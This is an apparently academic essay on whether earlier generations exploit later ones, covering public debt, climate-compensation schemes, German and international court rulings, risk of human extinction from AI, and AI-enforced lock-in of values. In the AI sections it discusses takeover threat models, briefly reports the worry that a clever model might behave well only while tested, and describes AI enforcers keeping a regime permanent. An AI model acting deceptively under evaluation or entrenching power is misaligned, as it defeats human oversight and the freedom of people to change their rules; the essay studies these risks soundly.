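Mulkeen (2022), in *Austerity will burden future generations, not government debt*, uses Madison's test for whether the debt is unfair, which is whether the debts passed to later people exceed the advances made to them. By this test, what the government did with the money matters more than the size of the debt. Mulkeen contrasts a loan for an enormous fireworks display with a loan for a war to end all wars. Later people who help pay for the fireworks are probably worse off, whereas those who help pay for a lasting peace may be much better off. Refusing to borrow can also burden the young if the government saves money by cutting their education.

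Suppose a government borrows 500. It spends 300 on people who will be dead when the debt falls due and 200 on things that benefit the people who will repay it. Leaving interest aside, those people repay 500, which is 300 more than was spent for their benefit, so the loan fails Mulkeen's test.

But whether the people who repay gain from the loan depends on what the 200 is worth to them. If it is worth only what it cost, they receive 200, pay 500, and are 300 worse off than they would have been without the loan. The exchange was then not mutually beneficial, and on Nozick's distinction B did not get an offer. If the 200 instead went on a vaccination programme worth 600 to them, they are 100 better off than they would have been without the loan, but they would have been 400 better off if they had repaid only what the government spent on them. This second case is much like the surgeon's fee,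 since both sides gain and the stronger side keeps 300 that it should have paid itself.

Mulkeen treats advances and benefits as the same thing, but they can differ. The vaccine loan counts as exploitation only if we compare the debt with what A spent on B. If we compared it with what the spending was worth to B, the benefit of 600 would exceed the debt of 500, and A would have done nothing wrong.

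Mulkeen considers the objection that such debt is really theft. If I leave a group dinner without paying, the other diners have to cover my share. I have exchanged nothing with them, so I might as well have taken the money from their wallets. This objection is strong for the first version of the loan, in which B loses 300, but weaker for the vaccine loan, in which B benefits considerably.

Neither version is quite like the restaurant, because A got the money only because the lender expected B to be there. A closer analogy is a penniless man who gets a table because the waiter sees his rich friends sitting down with him, and who then slips out before the bill comes. Mulkeen draws on Warren Quinn's distinction between harming someone you have no use for, as a drunk driver does when he hits a pedestrian, and harming someone you need, as a killer does when he takes a man's organs. A borrower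 who spends 300 on himself and leaves the repayment to his successors needs them too. Since exploitation can be harmful as well as mutually beneficial, Mulkeen could say that A exploits B in both versions of the loan, and drop the claim that B has to gain.

Mulkeen argues that B still has a complaint even if it can do the same to generation C, because this would be a pyramid scheme. Each generation can recover its 300 from the next, so the first gains 300 for nothing and the last loses 300. The scheme becomes harder to sustain as birth rates fall. If every generation were half the size of the one before, each person's share of the 300 would double with each generation.

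Mulkeen does not want to blame everyone over sixty, since many of them opposed the borrowing and few set out to burden the young. So she adds a second condition, from Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice: A exploits B only if A's members also fail in their responsibility to help reform the institutions that make the unfair debts possible. People who have more power or have gained more have more of this responsibility. The condition is humane, but it has the odd consequence that two generations could leave identical debts and only the one that had not campaigned hard enough against them would count as exploiting its successors. It seems better to use the condition to decide whom to blame, and to judge by the terms of the loan whether B has a complaint.

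### Richer heirs and their bondholders

The people who repay may also be richer than the people who borrowed. That does not make the terms fair, just as a patient's ability to pay $50,000 does not entitle a surgeon to charge it. But it raises the question of which debts and benefits to count. Madison wanted to compare all the debts of the dead with all their advances. If the borrowers also left new roads and medicines worth 1,000, a shortfall of 300 on one loan looks like a small deduction from a generous legacy.

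This defence covers only what the borrowers themselves added. Suppose A inherited capital worth 1,000 and passed on capital worth 1,100, apart from anything the loan paid for. A can claim credit only for the extra 100, which reduces B's shortfall from 300 to 200. If A had passed on 1,500, B would have little to complain about. Whether today's public borrowing is exploitative therefore depends on the whole inheritance, not just on the size of the debt.

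Borrowing and repayment always take place between people who are alive at the same time, as Broome and Foley point out, so it is also misleading to picture B as sending money back to A. When the debt falls due, generation B's taxpayers pay its bondholders, some of whom inherited their bonds. If nobody abroad holds the debt, the repayment costs B as a whole nothing. B's loss comes earlier, when savers buy government bonds instead of building factories and so leave less capital behind. If the savers would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, B may not lose any capital either.

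The 500 that B repays may go from poorer members of B to richer ones. Mulkeen considers a related objection, that the real exploiters are capitalists rather than the old. She replies that exploitation by class and exploitation by generation can coexist, and describes a graduate who takes a six-month unpaid internship because the institutions his elders maintain have left him no better option. In that case the older generation acts unjustly, but the employer is the exploiter. Debt can work the same way if A creates the obligation and a bondholder's heirs collect on it. B's taxpayers then have a complaint, but only part of it is against A.

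### Charging later people for clean air

The philosopher John Broome thinks that emitting greenhouse gas is unjust because it harms other people for the emitter's benefit. He estimates that the gas each of us emits in a lifetime will shorten people's lives by a few months in total. Yet he argues in *Do not ask for morality* that we could cut emissions without the present generation giving anything up, and that later people should in effect pay us to do it. He has called this "efficiency without sacrifice".

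Suppose certain emissions are worth 10 to those who cause them and will do 100 of damage later. Stopping them would create a surplus of 90. If later people could pay the emitters any sum between 10 and 100, both sides would be better off. At a price of 30, for example, the emitters would gain 20 and later people would gain 70. Economists call a change that benefits some people and makes nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. (Which people will exist may depend on the policy, but the example needs only that whoever lives later is better off than whoever would have lived otherwise.)

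Later people cannot send money into the past. Broome imagines two islands, Windward and Leeward. Smog from Windward's factories blows down to Leeward, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back. But if the Windward Islanders have been floating gifts downwind, they can clean up their factories and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts. We likewise leave our successors roads, cities and unused resources. If we were going to leave them capital worth 200, we could cut our emissions at a cost of 10, leave capital worth 170 and consume 30 ourselves. Our successors would receive 30 less capital but avoid 100 of damage.

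Broome and Foley would put a price on carbon and compensate people for the higher cost of energy. The carbon revenue would not cover all the compensation, so governments would borrow the rest by issuing bonds. The bonds would raise interest rates and draw money out of conventional investment, which is how later people would pay. Because climate change unfolds over centuries, some bonds might have to run for 300 years. Few governments could borrow for so long on reasonable terms, so Broome and Foley propose the World Climate Bank of the paper's title. Owners of fossil fuel reserves would also be compensated, but only for the reserves' real value, which is limited because burning all of them would wreck the economy they are meant to supply.

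### The climate Mafia

Suppose burning down a shop is worth 10 to a gangster, as a warning to other shopkeepers, and would cost the shopkeeper 100. If the shopkeeper pays him 30 not to burn it down, both are better off than if he had. The numbers are the same as in the climate case, but few people would call the payment fair.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes a charge of this kind against proposals like Broome's. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017), he argues that the threat of extortion is already present in some climate policy proposals, and that values such as welfare can tempt us to "buy off, or perhaps to join, an intergenerational climate Mafia". The paper's subtitle describes this Mafia as masquerading as Robin Hood. If our successors will be richer than we are, taking 30 from them can look like redistribution. Broome himself warns against confusing greater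 equality with justice. If the Leeward Islanders are richer, the smog makes the islands more equal, but it is still unjust.

The dispute is about which benchmark of fairness to use. Later people who pay 30 gain 70 compared with a future in which we go on polluting, but they lose 30 compared with what we owe them, which is to stop without charging. The distinction between threats and offers can settle little here by itself. We recognise the gangster's proposal as a threat because the shopkeeper was better off before the gangster walked in. Later people have no such earlier situation, because they are born into the one we made. Whether we are threatening them or offering them something therefore depends on how we ought to have treated them.

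One might object that the living do not threaten anybody. They burn fuel to keep warm, and would do so whether or not anyone paid them to stop. Gardiner doubts that extortion requires an intention to extort or any communication with the victim. He may be right, but the emitters still seem less like the gangster than like another of Broome's characters, a man whose noise keeps his neighbour awake until she pays him to be quiet. He was harming her before she paid, and the payment adds something new. In the climate case, a payment of exactly 10 would only cover the living's cost of doing what they should do anyway. Anything above 10 is a profit from being able to do harm. I would call that exploitation even if "extortion" is too strong a word.

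The same arithmetic would also allow a price far above 30. Later people would rather pay 99 than suffer damage of 100, and they cannot bargain for a lower price. Their hypothetical consent is as uninformative as that of the boy whose parents sold him before he was conceived.

Broome says that his bargain, like the noisy neighbour's, perpetuates an injustice, though he thinks the worst of it is between rich and poor people living now, since economic growth may more than compensate later generations. He and Foley deny that the living have any right to compensation, and they want most of the gains to go to the poor and to people who have emitted little. They also accept that the best policy would require a sacrifice. *The Stern Review*, a 2007 study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, recommended giving up perhaps 2% of present income for a much larger gain in 150 years.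 But Broome thought the promises produced by 25 years of negotiations were far too small, and he concluded that continuing to demand a sacrifice would make "the best the enemy of the good".

This is a good reason to pay a ransom. Parents who pay a kidnapper do nothing wrong, and it would be absurd to tell them that the fair price for their child is zero. But the parents spend their own money, whereas in Broome's scheme the living decide to pay, set the amount, charge it to later generations and keep the proceeds. Those among the living who want to protect the future may have no better option, given how the others behave. That excuses the people who arrange the deal more than it excuses those who refuse to act without it.

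The case for paying also assumes that the living will cut emissions. If they take their 30 and don't make the cuts, later people suffer the damage anyway. The deal then leaves later people 30 worse off instead of 70 better off, and they cannot ask for the 30 back. The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues that the proposal rests on several questionable assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. Releasing the compensation only after the cuts had happened would help, but the people who would have to enforce this rule also stand to gain by relaxing it.

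Gardiner draws a different lesson from the failure of the negotiations. According to *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* (Fritsch 2026), he thinks the 2015 Paris Agreement is deeply flawed and attributes its flaws to the present generation's tyranny over later ones. On that diagnosis, Broome's proposal would pay the tyrant on the tyrant's own terms. Gardiner would rather build institutions that limit the tyrant's power. That is a better aim, but it takes longer to achieve, and the damage accumulates in the meantime.

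### Two courts on burdens shifted forward

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the country's climate law, several of them from young people. The law required emissions in 2030 to be 55% below their 1990 level but said little about later years. The judges used an expert estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its part in limiting warming to 1.75°C. The law would leave less than 1 gigatonne of this for the years after 2030. At the time of the ruling, Germany was emitting roughly 0.7 gigatonnes a year.

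Nearly everything people do still causes some emissions, so anyone living in Germany in the 2030s would have faced severe restrictions. The court held that one generation may not use up most of the emissions budget while giving up little itself if this leaves the next with a drastic burden and extensive losses of freedom. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out the later reductions. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

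The young complainants won by asserting their own future freedom. The judges said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights at present, although the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. No one had to prove that older Germans had exploited younger ones, because the law's uneven spread of the burden over time was enough.

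In November 2023 the same court struck down a German government measure fairly close to what Broome recommends. The government had moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the constitution limits public debt and allows emergency borrowing only for the emergency in question. A rule that protects later taxpayers from debt thus delayed spending that might have reduced the warming they face.

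In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, held unanimously in an advisory opinion that states have a duty under international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its obligations must stop, and must also make reparation to injured states if they can show that the breach caused their losses. Money would then go from those who do the harm to those who suffer it. Broome agrees that justice requires this, although under his own scheme later generations, who suffer the harm, would pay the earlier generations who cause it.

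The opinion gives future generations a smaller role. The judges used fairness between generations to interpret states' existing obligations, not to create separate ones. They also held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so even an uninjured state may demand that another comply. However, the opinion is not binding, and a government that demands compliance on behalf of people in 2200 is accountable to voters alive today.

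## Humanity exposed to the risk of extinction from AI

If advanced AI destroys humanity within the next few decades, most of the people it kills will be alive today. The puzzles about who will be born therefore matter less here than for debt and the climate. One could ask the potential victims what they think, and many can vote, but nobody has negotiated with them about the risk.

The fear is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at the kinds of thinking that bring power over the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that companies may soon be able to build such a system. He thinks that unless they give it goals that fit human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense.

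A few companies create most of this risk. Their owners and staff stand to gain most directly, and their customers get useful products. Everybody else may gain too if AI cures diseases or makes the world much richer. All eight billion of us are exposed to the risk, whether or not we gain from it.

### How large the risk is

Estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to near certainty. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Torres is sceptical of such forecasts. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, and reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023.

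Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

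On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, that figure fell to about 12%, and the figure for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%.

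The 24 figures are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The figures cannot be added together, since a single disaster might belong under several headings. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. They cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

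The study is more informative about who bears the risks and who should deal with them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated the public's vulnerability at 4 or 5 and its responsibility at 2 or 3. They typically rated the vulnerability of general-purpose AI developers at 3 or 4 and their responsibility at 4 or 5. Economists call this kind of mismatch moral hazard, because people take less care when others bear the consequences of their mistakes.

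### Why eight billion people cannot bargain

Suppose a worldwide campaign costing $8 billion, or a dollar a head, would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a 40-year-old American's life at $10 million, a typical figure, so the campaign would be worth $100,000 to each such person. But one person's dollar buys only one eight-billionth of the reduction, which is worth about a thousandth of a cent to them, so nearly everyone would rather the others paid, like the households near the polluting factory.

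Organising is also hard because the people at risk speak thousands of languages, disagree about whether the danger is real, and mostly have more pressing things to do. They cannot opt out of the risk either. A customer who dislikes an AI company can cancel a subscription, but this does not reduce the customer's chance of dying if the company builds something lethal.

Medical ethics gives patients a veto by requiring their informed consent. If everyone had a similar veto over AI, and only one person in a million objected on principle, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Others would pretend to object to get a larger payment. Häggström concedes that universal vetoes would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would have stopped much of the technological progress that made us rich. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that anything less than a veto is not really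 informed consent, because some people will be unable to opt out.

### What the exposed might accept

We can use the economist Jones's model to construct a hypothetical bargain with the people exposed to the risk. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 by standard estimates, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and we count present consumption as 1, the utility of being alive is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption.

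Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by *g*, but has a probability *p* of killing everyone. Without AI, each person has a utility of 6. With it, they have a chance of 1 − *p* of getting 6 + ln *g*, and otherwise get nothing. They gain from the gamble on average only if (1 − *p*)(6 + ln *g*) is at least 6, which means that

*p* ≤ ln *g* / (6 + ln *g*).

If AI made people ten times richer, they would accept a risk of up to about 28%. A 10% rise in consumption would justify a risk of about 1.6%. An extra $1,000 a year for someone who lives on $60,000, which a public dividend from AI might provide, would justify only about 0.3%.

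With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Economists often assume that the benefits fade faster. In one standard version, which Jones also uses, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility today is still 6, but it can never reach 7.

| Gain in consumption | Highest acceptable risk with logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk if utility stays below 7 |
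|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year on $60,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% |

The choice of utility function hardly matters for small gains but matters a great deal for large ones, because someone whose utility stays below 7 would not accept more than a one-in-seven (about 14%) risk of extinction even for infinite wealth. That limit is still too high, since it assumes that people would get no richer without AI. When Jones allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, the limit falls to about 7%.

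Longer lives raise the limit again, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption. With the same utility that diminishes faster, Jones finds that people should accept a 4.9% risk of extinction in exchange for 10% annual growth, and a 29% risk if AI also halved the death rate.

All these figures are break-even points, so they are not fair terms. Accepting a 28% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption is like paying the surgeon the full $100,000. If the true risk were 10%, people would need nearly twice their present consumption to break even with logarithmic utility, and three times as much if the value of extra consumption fell faster. They would gain only if their consumption were higher than that or the risk were lower.

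The calculation also puts a low price on the safety of the poor. By the logarithmic formula, someone living on $4,000 a year would accept a risk of about 5.7% for an extra $1,000, roughly twenty times the risk that someone on $60,000 would accept for the same sum. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to take such gambles. That doesn't make it acceptable for a company to pay them less for the same risk, just as a patient's desperation doesn't make it acceptable for a surgeon to charge more.

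The bargain also assumes that everyone receives the gain. In this model, people have no reason to accept any risk if neither their consumption nor their lifespan increases.

### Why nobody can pay afterwards

Everyday activities often put people at risk without their agreement, and we often compensate those who are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, a farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people living under such paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by debris, and he loses an arm to a falling part.

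The airlines could have paid everyone under the flight paths $0.50 in advance. Or they could pay each person injured by debris $500,000, an amount Endörfer assumes would make up for the loss. With ten expected victims, either scheme costs about $5 million. Before the accident, someone who cares only about average returns would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and would choose the advance payment if it rose to $1. But Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid.

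T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer uses the case against contractualists who judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. He would instead consider the complaint of whoever ends up injured. He argues that full compensation afterwards can answer this complaint, so his view need not forbid flying, even though losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday.

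After extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it, so any payment would have to come in advance, like Jeb's fifty cents. The callousness would be of a different kind, because it is callous to deny Jeb help we could easily give him, but after extinction nobody would be left to deny anyone help. Endörfer's view that no payment can make up for death is more relevant here. He thinks we should generally stop a practice if we can expect it to kill someone and others would lose much less than their lives if it stopped.

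Endörfer's test works badly for extinction, though. He counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling debris meets this condition because it will almost certainly hit at least one of the ten million people, but a 10% risk of extinction does not, because there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Yet on average the debris would injure ten people, while the extinction risk would kill 800 million. A rule that gives more weight to the debris must be wrong about risks that affect either everyone or no one.

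The prospect of paying damages normally gives companies a reason to be careful. An airline that expects to pay $500,000 for each injury will spend money inspecting its planes. No court could enforce a judgment after extinction, so a developer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would kill half of humanity or all of it. Legislators can require insurance, safety standards or fees, but somebody has to demand these before a disaster.

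Endörfer allows an exception when a deadly practice saves more lives than it takes. Ambulances may run red lights even though this will sometimes kill pedestrians, because more people would die if they waited. Some people think superintelligence also falls under this exception.

### A taxi and an operation

Häggström imagines that you and two relatives are in a taxi when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision to release GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to launch when he wrote in August 2025. The benefits of a new model are far greater than saving five minutes, but the stakes are also far greater, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike the taxi driver, OpenAI did not ask the people it might put at risk.

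Häggström does not demand zero risk, since we cross the street even though doing so might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. He hesitates to rely entirely on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they cannot do so because testers cannot try every situation and a sufficiently clever model might behave well only while it is being tested.

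The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Humanity survived the release of GPT-5, but that is little evidence that it will survive the release of a more capable model.

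Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical advances in medicine everyone now alive will die too. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years instead. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give existing people more years on average as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the risk of extinction. That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

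One can also wait while researchers make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's basic formula implies launching at once if the risk starts at 5%, waiting about eight months if it starts at 20%, and waiting just over nine years if it starts at 50%. He thinks safety work will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it. He denies that his models support any particular policy, and lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

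Bostrom is right that a world without superintelligence isn't safe. But his simplest model, which produces the 97% figure, is a poor guide to what people are morally allowed to do to each other. He notes that *p* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. The same calculation would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, since 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would think that permissible. Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

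Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Torres distinguishes between views on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and views on which losing everything that would have followed is a further evil. On the second kind of view, Bostrom's calculation omits most of what is at stake. In a note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from that perspective too, but that this work "might never get done". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that unacceptable from someone who did so much to draw attention to the interests of future generations. But Häggström's own case against the gamble is mostly about people alive now. He had called the appeal to distant generations an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

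Counting future people does not always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as we give the future more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate for all later generations, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because so many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

The most important difference between Bostrom's operation and a real one is that a real patient decides whether to have it. Bostrom's surgeon would operate on eight billion people at once, including healthy teenagers who might prefer to wait fifty years for a better surgeon. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

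Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, and that they may not live to see a later one. A dying woman of 85 cannot bargain with the people who want to slow AI down, and a healthy teenager cannot bargain with the people who want to speed it up. This makes it harder to say what fair terms for "humanity" would be, since anyone who negotiated for the exposed would have to choose between their interests.

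### Whether it is exploitation

Developers save money because the people they put at risk cannot bargain. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death amounts to a $10,000 loss for each American. If people could charge for bearing this risk, a company would have to pay them trillions of dollars in the United States alone, make its systems much safer, or stop. Because they cannot, the company imposes the risk without paying for it. People may get better products in return, but nobody has made sure that those products are worth the risk.

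But a company can endanger people without using them. Exploiters in Goodin's sense need their victims' cooperation, and an AI developer in California needs nothing from a farmer in Malawi. The developer would profit just as much if Malawi were uninhabited. The fact that the developer saves money does not fully answer this objection, since a drunk driver saves the taxi fare and we do not say that he exploits the pedestrian he hits.

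Whether the stronger party exploits the weaker depends partly on whether it relies on the other's weakness. If a chemical firm puts its most dangerous plant in a town because people there are too poor to sue, it is natural to say the firm exploits them, even if it never employs them or sells them anything. AI developers did not choose humanity for its weakness, but Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation in its place. A developer that does this to keep taking risks is trying to keep the people at risk unable to refuse, and it profits if it succeeds. "Exploitation" describes that conduct quite well. A company that builds a dangerous system but would accept whatever rules the public chose is better described as reckless.

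Developers and their children would also die if an AI system killed everyone, which gives developers a reason for caution that the owner of a distant chemical plant lacks. But the taxi driver would die too, and that does not entitle him to jump the bridge with passengers on board. Developers may also gain far more than the people they endanger. In the logarithmic model, someone who already consumes ten times the average and expects a further tenfold increase would accept a risk of up to about 22%, while a person who expects only a 10% rise would accept up to 1.6%. At a risk of 10%, the developer would gladly go ahead and the other person would want to stop.

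### Measuring public buy-in

Many people exposed to this risk like AI and pay to use it, but paying for help with emails is not consent to risking everyone's life. They bear the same risk whether they subscribe or not, so subscribing is not evidence that they accept it. Even if it were, they could not consent on behalf of people who have never used AI.

Häggström called for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and later for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A majority can still impose a risk on a minority, but majority consent would be a large improvement on a decision by a few executives. No such election exists. A vote in the United States, where the leading AI companies are, would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

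In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported on the statement in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right. The signatures show that the demand has wide appeal, but the signatories are not a representative sample of humanity. The statement also doesn't specify whose support would count or how to measure it.

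A survey that accompanied the statement gives better evidence of public opinion, though only in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults taken between 29 September and 5 October. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, like the rules for medicines. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The institute has a strong view on the matter, and the results might have been less lopsided if respondents had first read about AI's potential benefits, such as cures for Alzheimer's disease. But the bias would have to be very large for a majority to actually support the present course.

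The respondents asked for safety first, whereas the hypothetical bargain assumes that enough money will make up for any risk short of certain death. Nobody in this survey had to choose between, say, much longer lives with a 5% chance of extinction, and neither the longer lives nor the risk. But for people who think no payment can make up for death, demanding proof of safety makes sense as a condition of the bargain.

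Governments may have a duty to protect people exposed to the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not a majority asks them to. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, states owe people this protection even if those people are paid to bear the risk or a majority accepts it. The duty could be hard to enforce, because the governments that owe it also want the economic and military benefits of AI.

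### The race and the subscribers' suit

A developer can reply that stopping would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the same system a few months later. This is partly true, since a company that slows down loses customers and investors, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Häggström compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. He thinks this explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it.

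Competitive pressure has some force as an excuse for a company that would gladly slow down if others did, but none for a company that resists a rule binding them all. It also doesn't make the outcome fair to the people exposed, who bear the same risk whether one company chose it or ten felt forced into it. If the race is exploitative, the exploitation is structural, because the rules of the race let each competitor gain by leaving people outside the industry to bear the danger. The obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down together.

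On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement, and an illegal one among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

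Antitrust law protects customers because competitors who agree to hold back can leave them with worse products or higher prices. That is sensible when the people who buy a product are also the ones it might harm. If AI companies agree to release their next models a year late, subscribers may lose something, but they and billions of people who have never paid for a chatbot may be safer. Subscribers could challenge the agreement in court as customers. People who have bought nothing from these companies have no such claim if the companies don't delay, and they would not be alive to sue if AI caused human extinction.

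## Future people bound by institutions and values that AI makes permanent

Humanity could survive advanced AI and still lose control of its future. Every regime so far has eventually fallen or changed, partly because rulers die and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. AI could remove both limits, and whoever controls it first might then decide how everyone after them lives. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that later people cannot realistically change the rulers, rules or values they inherit.

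### How an arrangement could outlast its makers

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most thorough case that lock-in is possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AGI.

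Constitutions usually drift because judges die and their successors read the text differently. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand the text as its authors do, make enforcing it the system's goal, and store copies of the system in many places. Whenever a working copy had learned so much that it might no longer enforce the constitution as intended, the government could reload the original to check the copy. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

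The constitution also needs enforcers. Dictators depend on officers and police who may change sides, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI than from people. AI soldiers and police could obey the constitution and stop anyone from building AI soldiers or police that would not obey it.

The remaining threats to these institutions, rivals and unexpected inventions, could also diminish. A single dominant power has no rivals, and several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but they would become rarer as people and AI discovered most of what there is to discover.

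Rulers would not need all of this at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

An AI enforcer would also change an old debate about whether the dead can rule the living. Gosseries (2021) argues in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* that they cannot. A generation can leave rules behind, but ruling requires enforcement, and its enforcers die too, so later people can change the rules or ignore them. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead do subject the living to their will when later officials accept the old rules and have the power to enforce them. Those officials could still all decide to stop enforcing the rules. An AI built to enforce a constitution would be present when later people broke it and would not stop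 enforcing it, so Gosseries's argument would no longer apply.

Some writers doubt that this will happen. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that permanent values would require one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. He thinks only a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI would come close, and he considers that unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to face competition from aliens in about a billion years. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"* and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not certain either, and expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be.

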